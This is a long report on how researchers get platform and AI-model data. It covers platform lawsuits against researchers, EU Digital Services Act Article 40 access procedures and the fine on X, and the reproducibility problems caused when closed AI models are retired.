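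X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, which heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The Knight Institute and its allies have asked the courts to go further and hold that a company may not use its terms of service to shut down research in the public interest. The judges could rule for CCDH on damages alone, without deciding that question.

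Later in 2024, another judge, William Alsup, dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells public data. He doubted that X was trying to protect its users' privacy, since it was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" of their posts "so long as it gets paid", Courthouse News reported. He let X seek permission to file a new complaint, so the dismissal was not necessarily final.

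### The cost of being sued

Dang reported that 104 of the 167 respondents (62%) to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's survey were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings. The Coalition sent out the survey about six weeks after X sued CCDH and six months before Breyer's ruling, so it may have reached researchers when they were most worried. The researcher who had moved a study of how people discussed rape to another platform cited both the legal risk and doubts about the validity of data collected without the API.

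Winning in court does not remove the risk, because the defence is expensive. CCDH has been fighting X for more than three years. X also sued Media Matters, which had reported that big brands' advertisements were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute. In December 2025 an appeals court let X continue its cases against the group in Ireland and Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

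Platforms are not the only ones who sue researchers. Activists sued Stanford University and some of its researchers over a project that had reported election posts to social media companies. The courts dismissed the case, but Agents of Influence's *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, written by one of the researchers, puts the legal fees at millions of dollars. The suit did not concern data collection, but a university lawyer deciding whether to approve a scraping project will probably consider such costs.

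### Defences against AI companies

Companies that build AI models scrape websites for training data, and platforms have responded by making scraping harder. The oldest defence is a file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated programs should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and some AI companies may be ignoring the file. Platforms have therefore turned to stronger technical measures, which also stop researchers.

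McGrady and colleagues write that in the summer of 2024, shortly after news broke that OpenAI had scraped YouTube, someone from Google warned them at a conference that the company would probably crack down. Some months later, YouTube blocked the group of computers they used for research. They had been using yt-dlp, the same tool the chip maker NVIDIA had used to collect videos for its AI models. When they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the error message that blocked users receive, they found hundreds of results from that year.

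YouTube had good reasons to act. Serving millions of videos to AI companies costs money, and few people who upload a video of a family birthday expect it to be used to train a model. But this kind of block targets computers and patterns of requests, regardless of what the data are for. McGrady and colleagues found other ways to continue, though they did not know how long these would last. They suggest that platforms might worry less about other kinds of scraping if AI companies had to pay for training data.

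### Which method lasts longest

Data collected without permission are not necessarily worse than official data. McGrady and colleagues point to studies that used TikTok's official research API and found that well over half of all videos were posted on a Saturday. If people uploaded evenly through the week, the figure would be about 14%. TikTok's research staff told them that the API covered only the videos that the staff themselves analysed, which would help explain the result.

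Bekavac and Mayer's comparison is more systematic and also favours the unofficial data. Their test account received posts that the Meta Content Library excluded because of its follower limit, and more information about each post than the library supplied. The Canadian team's scraped Instagram posts were at least consistent with its older CrowdTangle data.

The methods differ more in how easily an unwilling company can stop them.

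| Method | What the company can do | What limits the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Block the computers, require a login, sue | Stricter barriers also inconvenience ordinary visitors |
| Browser extension | Change the page's code, ban the researchers' accounts | The program runs on the volunteers' own computers |
| Data donation | Delay the file or leave things out of it | In the EU, users have a legal right to their data |
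| Test accounts | Delete the accounts | A careful test account looks much like a new user |

Data donation is probably the most durable of these methods in Europe, because a company that refuses a user's request may break the law. But it depends on the company supplying a complete file, and errors can go unnoticed for years, as they did in Facebook's data for Social Science One. A team could check the files by asking some donors to also run a browser extension and comparing the two records for the same days.

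Researchers have no substitute for scraping when they study a whole platform. They cannot work out how many videos YouTube has, for example, from donated data or test accounts. But scraping is also the easiest method to block and carries the clearest legal risk, although X has since promised to permit it for eligible researchers. A team that depends on scraping should save its data as it goes and expect to lose access partway through.

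## The European right to platform data

A company can block a scraper or delete a test account, and researchers usually have no right to object. In the European Union, however, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to supply data for certain kinds of research. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, call it the first legal right of independent researchers to platform data in the public interest.

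Article 40 applies to services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 such services by the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT is one of them, and its duties begin in January 2027. The Act requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take measures against those risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Researchers can use Article 40 only to study these risks and measures.

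### Public data and internal data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to request data, depending on whether the public can already see it.

| | Public-data route, Article 40(12) | Vetted route, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts | Internal data, such as records of which posts each user saw |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is established |
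| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not required | Required |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under both, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only what they need, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They do not have to work in the EU. According to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for internet research, the only geographical limit is that the study must concern risks in the EU.

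The Act requires platforms to provide access to public data "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time. A platform that fully complied would let researchers follow a rumour in its first hours, as CrowdTangle did.

The vetted route covers data that outsiders have rarely seen. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples such as users' engagement histories, the data used to personalise recommendations, advertisement prices, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. The academics on the 2020 US election project needed records like these logs when they asked Meta about its emergency measures, and they had to accept Meta's refusal. If a team studying an election in the EU made a similar request today, a regulator would decide whether to grant it.

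### A vetted application, step by step

Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether a video platform with its European headquarters in Ireland recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers. The team needs non-public data on which videos the platform recommended to users of each age.

The team first has to find out what data exist. Each platform must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, with suggested conditions of access. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and the team can also request unlisted data.

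The team then applies through an online portal run by the Commission. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, lists seven conditions that each researcher must meet:

1. They are affiliated with a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed who funds the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
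5. They need the data they are requesting, for the period they are requesting.
6. The study will contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU and assessing the measures against them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

The team can apply to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one, which makes the decision either way because the platform is established in Ireland. If the team applies to the Dutch regulator, that office makes a first assessment and forwards it to Ireland with the application. The Irish regulator encourages EU researchers to start with their own country's regulator because it expects a high volume of applications. It reads documents only in English or Irish.

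The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives the team its reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets out what data the platform must provide, how, and between which dates. The platform might have to send the data to the team, or only let the team analyse them in a secure computer system. The regulator publishes a summary of each request on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

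The platform can ask the regulator to change the request on two grounds. It can argue that it does not have the data, for example because it does not know how old its users are. It can also argue that access would create a serious risk to the security of its service or to confidential information. The regulator then considers how likely the harm is and whether the conditions of access already prevent it.

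If the platform disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails. Either side can go to court at any time. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, warns that a platform may have to appeal soon after receiving the reasoned request if it thinks the researchers should get no data.

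| Stage | Who acts | Limit in working days |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Irish regulator | 80, or longer with reasons |
| Request for mediation | Platform | 5 |
| Choosing a mediator and starting | Both | 20 |
| Mediation | Both | 40 |
| Total | | 145 |

The 145 working days come to about seven months, not counting the time the platform takes to object, the time the regulator takes to answer, or any court case. A team that wants internal data about an election would have to apply long before the campaign.

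The platform must provide the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. It cannot require the team to delete or refresh the data, or restrict the use of standard analysis tools, unless the reasoned request says so. These rules are a clear improvement on the terms platforms write themselves, such as TikTok's request that researchers refresh their data every 15 days. The regulator continues to supervise the team and can end its access if the team no longer meets the conditions.

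### The first year of applications

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying nobody had yet obtained access, but regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start.

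*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS said that regulators had still not approved any applications. If the 80-day limit applied to all 49 applications, it had run out for the last of them about a week earlier. In that case, the regulators must have rejected the applications or extended the deadline, unless researchers withdrew some. Weller also said that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

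*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) contradicts her account. It said on 4 September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But the press release it linked to, from October 2025, said only that AlgorithmWatch had made one of the first requests for access, to learn how many people still visited websites after a search and how many just read the summary. The group was looking forward to seeing how German regulators handled the request. Vermeulen and Lemoine almost certainly mistook the request for approved access.

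It is too early to tell from these figures whether the vetted route will work. The regulators were applying new rules to very sensitive data, and a platform could challenge their first approval in court, so they had reason to be careful. One Irish office also handles most of the work. But a researcher who applied on the first day and was still waiting in September 2026 had already waited longer than many research grants allow.

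### A rejected application

One of the first teams to apply describes a rejection in *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi). The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had helped some candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks.

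The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably supply, and for internal data such as user-reported posts and TikTok's enforcement guidelines. It applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days.

The team had failed five of the seven conditions. Its members worked full time at universities, but it had not proved that they belonged to a research organisation because it had submitted documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. It had also not said enough about its independence from commercial interests, its security measures, why it needed the data for the period it requested, or how it would publish results without exposing personal data. Its funding disclosure and the purpose of its study were apparently acceptable.

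Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but Irish law governed the procedure and the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion. They had also written the application like a grant proposal, with a data management plan that followed standards that had satisfied research funders, whereas the regulator had to make a legal decision that could be challenged in court.

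They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Projects involving several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak. Few researchers have easy access to all these people, so the procedure will probably favour large universities with strong legal departments, even though the application is free.

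They also warn against applying before being fully prepared, because weak applications take up the time of an office with limited staff. This is reasonable advice, but it was hard to follow in October 2025, before the regulators had published much of their guidance. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work, and they still badly misjudged the requirements, so most other early applicants probably did too.

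Finally, Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that an approved team will usually be unable to share internal data with anyone else, so peer reviewers may have no way to check its findings. They suggest that journals may need new forms of review for very sensitive research. Another team could presumably apply for the same data, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure, and the platform might no longer have it.

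### Privacy, trade secrets and the meaning of "data"

While the Commission was preparing the detailed rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out in her talk that the same companies regularly sell data.

Her reply works well for public posts, which X sells to almost anyone, but less well for internal data. A record of every video a person has watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, even if it doesn't include their name. Goanta and Iamnitchi, despite their rejection, think strict safeguards are right for such data. Under the vetting rules, the regulator checks the team's security and can require that the data never leave a secure computer system.

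Trade secrets are a harder problem because the data that would explain a platform's recommendations may also be valuable to its competitors. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, but they may justify stricter conditions. These conditions also burden researchers. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, told a meeting in Paris that there was a tension between keeping data secure and keeping them usable.

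Researchers and platforms also disagree about what the law means by "data", which neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. Those suit a researcher who wants to count things, but one studying how moderators make decisions may need internal documents, such as the guidelines that Goanta and Iamnitchi requested.

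The delegated regulation supports a fairly broad reading, since its examples include data on how moderation systems work, and it says that the kinds of data researchers can request may change. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) argues that vetted researchers need broad access for the Act to achieve its aims. But researchers cannot know whether regulators will accept this argument until one approves a request for internal documents.

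Which procedure applies depends on whether the data count as public or internal. Meta, for instance, does not consider age-restricted posts publicly accessible, so a team that wants them may have to apply to a regulator and wait for months, although many users can see the posts. A team that asks a regulator for data it could get elsewhere has to justify the request. Evidence that the other source is unreliable can be enough, and researchers have such evidence for TikTok, whose API returned far too many videos posted on Saturdays.

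Outsiders also struggle to request data they do not know exist. The catalogues should help, but Weller called them underdeveloped and superficial, and GESIS was about to launch a service to monitor them.

Even a successful applicant has to rely on data that the platform supplies, and those data can be wrong, as Facebook's were for Social Science One. Alamercery acknowledged the problem and recommended checking internal data against advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents. The Commission's public database of more than 45 billion moderation decisions could also help, although its contents come from the platforms too.

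### The fine on X

Public data should be easier to get, but the platforms decide who qualifies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act. Of this, €40 million was for denying researchers access to public data. The full reasons became known in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision, which they called censorship.

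Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, examined the copy in detail. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, and Seiling coordinates a project that monitors researchers' requests, so both have an interest in wider access. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It often rejected applications for a reason it had not raised before.

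The few researchers X accepted got access equivalent to its paid Pro tier. The Commission was therefore asking X to share only data that it already sold.

X also interpreted the rules very narrowly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of a researcher in the United States who wants to study attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, including some in the EU. X would have rejected the application because the researcher was outside the EU. It would also have objected that the study was about how people misuse X rather than how X works, and that it was not only about the EU. The Commission rejected all three arguments. A study can look at other countries if that helps explain risks in the EU, and researchers can study what people post as well as how a platform is designed.

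The Commission also found that X could not charge for this access or require researchers to belong to an institution. It told X to let researchers ask for higher quotas. X won on only one disputed point, how long it gave access.

The Commission's most important finding for researchers who collect data without permission was that a contractual ban on independent access to public data, which covers scraping, was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". In X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the American judge had not needed to decide whether X's ban was valid. In the EU, researchers who meet the conditions can now scrape without asking first. X may still block their computers if it detects them, and they would then have to show that they qualify.

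### What X agreed to change

The Commission found X's first proposals inadequate and accepted a revised set on 15 July 2026. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) lists three commitments. X must state in its terms of service that eligible researchers may scrape public data. It must also assess applications faster, without excluding eligible researchers "in error", and give free access to its API with enough data.

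Samuel calls this a partial victory and gives two reasons for caution. The Commission published few details, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly X must reply or how much data it must provide. X may also have made the commitments mainly to avoid daily fines. A court case over the Commission's decision was still pending in late July, and X's duties could change if it wins. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to take part in the case.

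Outsiders will be able to judge the commitments by applying for data and comparing the results. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project of the Weizenbaum Institute and the European New School of Digital Studies, already runs a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. When Samuel wrote, the tracker had no record of X granting any researcher direct access. Some applicants had gone through repeated rounds of questions that seemed to be written in advance.

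The tracker covers only researchers who choose to report, and those with a complaint are probably more likely to do so. It therefore cannot give an acceptance rate, and does not contradict the 4.7% in the Commission's decision. It is more useful for showing how a platform turns people down. If X still sends the same questions after July 2026, the tracker should show this.

Researchers also had difficulty with platforms other than X. Weller said that platforms' procedures for public data differed greatly and that some were slow to respond. In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In its May 2026 summary of enforcement, the Commission mentioned the fine on X and commitments it had accepted from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

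In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the Collaboratory asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries. Meta would find it hard to argue that such a list is misleading, because Facebook's executives once preferred view counts to CrowdTangle's engagement figures.

### Going to court in Berlin

Researchers can sue for access without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit group in Berlin, asked X for public posts to study possible manipulation before Hungary's 2026 election. X refused, and DRI sued. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Berlin ordered X to give DRI access through its API until 30 June, without quotas. Its authors work for DRI and the legal group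 that supported the case.

The court first had to decide whether it could hear the case. Companies in the EU normally have to be sued where they are established, which for X is Ireland, and litigation there is expensive. Torts (wrongs that do not arise from a contract) are an exception. The court treated X's refusal to provide data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Germany.

The court also ruled that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals counted as researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation. It also found DRI's data protection measures adequate, which X had called insufficient without saying what was wrong with them.

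The ruling does not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere, and it concerned an urgent case with an obvious link to an election. A study of how teenagers use a platform might not be urgent enough for the same fast procedure. German courts also typically expect an applicant to act within one or two months, and DRI had lost an earlier case against X about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long. For the Hungarian study, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

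DRI got its court order about seven weeks into the six months it wanted to study, far sooner than any vetted applicant got internal data. A researcher who needs public posts and has a lawyer may therefore do better by suing than by answering more of the platform's questions.

### The British proposal

The UK left the EU before the Act took effect, and British researchers are also asking for better access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) makes the case on behalf of a taskforce that the research programme Smart Data Research UK set up and funds. Boutopoulou is the lead author of the taskforce's report.

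Boutopoulou's main example is child safety. In August 2026, in a settlement that a court still had to approve, Meta agreed to limit by default how long American teenagers can spend on its services and to curb their use late at night. The British government expects similar protections for users in the UK. She asks who will be able to check independently whether these protections work, now that researchers have lost free Twitter data and CrowdTangle.

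A team studying this in the EU could apply for internal records of how long teenagers used Instagram before and after the change. British researchers can also apply under Article 40, which does not require applicants to work in the EU, but their study must help to explain risks there. They could probably include British teenagers as a comparison group, but a study of British teenagers alone would be much harder to justify.

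## Where closed AI models resemble these cases and where they differ

In March 2023, the month after Twitter announced the end of free access to its data, users of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex got even less warning. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex by Thursday. It told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex at some tasks.

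After criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could apply through a form to keep using Codex. The company decided whom to approve, but did not make clear who counted as a researcher or how long they would wait, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". Meta also made researchers apply when it closed CrowdTangle, but it gave them a different tool, whereas the researchers OpenAI approved could keep using Codex itself. This helped teams in the middle of a project but did little for anyone who might want to check one of the 96 or more Codex papers a few years later.

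### Shutdowns since Codex

Companies now usually give more notice before they retire a model.

| What the company closed | Notice |
|---|---|
| Codex, 2023 | 3 days |
| Free Twitter API, 2023 | 7 days |
| Claude 3 models, 2025–2026 | 60 to 114 days |
| GPT-4o, January 2027 | 3 months |
| CrowdTangle, 2024 | 5 months |
| GPT-5, December 2026 | 6 months |

The range for the Claude 3 models comes from *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how programmers cope with shutdowns. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave three months for GPT-4o. OpenAI mentions no such concern about GPT-4o in its list of shutdowns. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

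Even six months is short compared with the time it takes to publish a paper and have others check it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common AI models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of these, the company had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

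That 42% is out of date because the team counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one. Most of the 1,302 papers on GPT-4o probably appeared after January 2025, so the share is now probably above half. The team also extracted the model names using one of the two dated versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI will shut down.

The shutdown of a model can interrupt a study, as the end of the academic track interrupted the Brazilian election project. *LLM Judges as Raters* used twelve models to grade student essays in Portuguese and was meant to use the same twelve for essays in English. Between the two stages, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and the service began refusing requests for it, so only eleven models graded the English essays.

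### Replacement, price and silent change

The replacements that companies suggest can make old comparisons meaningless. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both. A team that followed this advice to repeat a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would be comparing gpt-6-luna with itself.

A company can also remove a model from one product and keep selling it in another. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Researchers could still query the model, but they could no longer observe how people used it in the chatbot.

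Price has mattered less for models than it did on X. The closest parallel is OpenAI's offer of "dedicated capacity", which in some cases lets a customer keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI publishes no price and refers customers to its sales team, so the offer is probably beyond most research budgets.

Recent evidence of silent change is weak, partly because nobody outside the company can tell when it happened. OpenAI can switch customers who use an undated name such as "gpt-4o" from one dated version to another. In a forum thread last active in June 2026, a customer compared the undated gpt-realtime-mini with a version dated October 2025 and reported a "regression" in languages other than English. This is a single complaint, and OpenAI may dispute it.

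Researchers can avoid that kind of switch by requesting a dated version, which OpenAI says it will not change in ways that affect the output. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) write in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* that nobody has yet shown how far this promise holds in practice.

### What a company could bring back

A model is much easier to preserve than a platform's past. Even if X reopened the academic track tomorrow, nobody could collect new data on how people argued during the 2020 election, because those people have moved on and many of their posts are gone. A model is a fixed file of numbers, so researchers could still ask it new questions in ten years if someone keeps the file and a computer that can run it.

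Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has taken a step in this direction. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and it lists restricted research on past models among the downsides of retiring them. But outside researchers can't use weights that stay on the company's own disks, just as they can't use the Twitter archive that the Library of Congress keeps closed.

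Anthropic has shown that it can keep a model available after retiring it. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API. It says it intends to approve requests liberally. It has not promised to keep other retired models available in this way.

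The weights may not be enough to repeat an old experiment. Michaelov and colleagues point out that hidden instructions, filters, hardware and software versions also affect what a closed model outputs. To restore the system researchers had tested, a company would have to keep a record of these too.

For now, a funded team checking a Twitter study can still buy the surviving posts from X. A team checking a study of a retired OpenAI model can't buy new answers from that model through OpenAI's standard API, which offers only the models the company still runs.

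### Saved answers

Researchers who study AI models can often publish all their data, which Twitter's rules generally prevented researchers using its data from doing. The essay-grading study released all 110,571 of its requests with the models' answers, and Zhang and Yang released 14,882 requests that they had sent to their graders.

Many researchers do not take advantage of this. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to include complete data and code, and only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

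OpenAI cannot be blamed for missing files. A changed model could explain the variation in the five studies that ran, but some variation was to be expected because models also give different answers to the same question. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* cites Angermeir and colleagues' work as evidence that model retirement is the one obstacle specific to commercial models.

Saved answers also cover only the questions the first team asked. According to the same paper, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer submit the prompts from their published study to text-davinci-003 after OpenAI withdrew the model.

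Zhang and Yang found that Mistral-Small 3.2 gave nearly every proposal the same score. When they reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the scores varied more, though still less than those of the previous model version, so the fault depended partly on the wording. If Mistral-Small had been a closed model that its maker had since retired, researchers could have found the fault in the saved scores but could not have traced part of it to the wording.

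### Invented questions and real conversations

Privacy is a much weaker reason to restrict research on AI models than on platforms. A social media study usually involves the personal data of people who never agreed to take part. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, note that much research on AI models involves no personal data. A team can send a chatbot 1,000 invented questions about medicines without learning anything about a real patient. The main exception they give is a test that makes a model reveal personal information from its training data.

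The difference disappears when researchers want to know what people do with a chatbot. To find out how many users ask about medicines, or whether they follow the advice, researchers need real conversations. These can contain details about health, work or relationships that people would not post publicly, so they are closer to private messages than to tweets. Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers they studied shared any information about usage trends. Companies could publish summary figures, such as the share of conversations about medicines, without exposing anyone, but outsiders could not check those figures without the underlying records.

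### Why companies close models

Companies keep a model's weights secret partly to prevent misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. OpenAI restricts even API access to some computer security tools. Its *Changelog* describes two access tiers for "approved defenders", which the company introduced in August 2026.

Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors advanced capabilities without equally strong safeguards. Measures against it could also affect researchers, since a study that sends 100,000 automated questions may look like distillation. YouTube's defences against AI companies blocked researchers in a similar way.

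These are good reasons for keeping the weights of the newest models secret. They do not explain why a company retires an old model, which it could keep behind the same API with the same filters. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives different reasons for a group of retirements announced in April 2026, namely reliability and making it "easier for developers to choose the right models". An easier choice does not help a researcher who already knows which model a paper used.

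Commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questioned Anthropic's cost argument. One asked how OpenAI could offer around 100 models. Another suggested running old models occasionally, since most of the cost probably comes from answering millions of users, but added that setting up the software each time might be expensive. Anthropic's argument is convincing for a model that must answer the public at any hour, but it is weaker for research, because a team checking an old result could wait for a week when the model was running.

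X and Meta had weaker reasons for closing their tools. X blamed scammers, but the free access it kept was more useful to scammers than to researchers. *The Accountability Paradox* points out that platforms have also cited privacy while commercial partners kept extensive access to data. That criticism mostly does not apply to retired AI models, because companies normally withdraw them from all customers. What journalists found with CrowdTangle had embarrassed Meta before it closed the tool. Kapoor and Narayanan call OpenAI's shutdown of Codex hasty and haphazard, but they do not suggest that OpenAI wanted to stop research.

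### Whether open-weight models can stand in

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping their own copy of an open-weight model. They can also see the probability it gives to each possible next word, which companies rarely disclose in full for closed models. In a study of medical diagnosis, for example, these probabilities help show how confident the model is. Asking a chatbot how sure it is works less well because its stated confidence may not match the probabilities.

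The main objection is that open-weight models are less capable. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

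The lag may be longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But its evidence comes from private tests, which may exaggerate the gap because they often run open-weight models through outside services that can make them perform worse.

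A lag of four to eight months is short for research. Wolfrath and colleagues found that the median model in their study reached its retirement date 538 days after the paper appeared. By then, anyone could probably download a model at least as capable overall. This also weakens the argument that retired models should stay closed to prevent misuse, although a general index does not measure how dangerous a model is.

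Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally not choose a closed model for its reported performance alone. This is sound advice for most studies, but a team that wants to know whether the newest models can help someone break into computers cannot wait eight months. An open-weight model also cannot replace ChatGPT in a study of how ChatGPT affects its users. Large open-weight models need expensive computers, though companies rent them out cheaply. Researchers who use an open-weight model should save a copy in case the original download disappears.

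### Which findings survive a shutdown

How much a shutdown matters depends on what a paper claims. The table adapts Michaelov and colleagues' framework, uses invented examples, and adds a last row for claims about models in general.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can a closed model support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | A chatbot recommended a dangerous dose | Yes |
| How often a named model does it | Model A recommends a dangerous dose in 4% of answers | Only if the company keeps that version fixed and available |
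| How two named models compare | Model A does it less often than model B | Only if both stay fixed, and only as complete products |
| Why it happens | Model A learned the doses from outdated leaflets | No, because the weights and training data are secret |
| How models behave in general | Models give worse advice when patients describe symptoms vaguely | Not alone; it needs tests on several models |

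A Codex paper showing that a program could turn plain English into working code still proves that this is possible. A paper reporting how often Codex succeeded at a particular task is now a historical record, which nobody can check by running Codex again. Similarly, some Twitter findings are tied to the platform at a particular time, such as how politicians used it in 2018, while a claim about how people argue online should also hold on Reddit.

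The last kind of claim is the safest from shutdowns, provided that researchers tested it on models from several makers. If one model disappears, other researchers can repeat the test on the rest. At least one of the models should have open weights, so that part of the evidence stays available.

### Closed models as graders

A closed model that grades essays or the answers of other models is an instrument whose workings are secret, like a watch that scores sleep. In the essay-grading study, the largest shift between two versions was 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, enough to make a school's results appear to fall from one year to the next.

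The twelve models also differed from one another by up to 219 points on the same essays. Yet all of them agreed with human graders about equally well by the usual measure, which compares rankings and spread but ignores whether a grader is harsh or lenient, so a researcher who checked only that measure would miss the difference.

Scores on AI benchmarks can change for the same reason. In the Arena-Hard test, a judge model compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that repeating the test unchanged moved the overall score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, while using a different judge moved it by up to four. If two published scores came from different judges, the choice of judge alone could explain a three-point lead. The experiment covered only one pair of closely matched models, so the verdicts on individual questions were probably less stable than usual.

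Researchers also cannot assume that a newer judge is a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested successively larger versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one brought a reliable improvement. Stronger judges were less likely to favour an answer for its length or its position in the pair, but they still did so.

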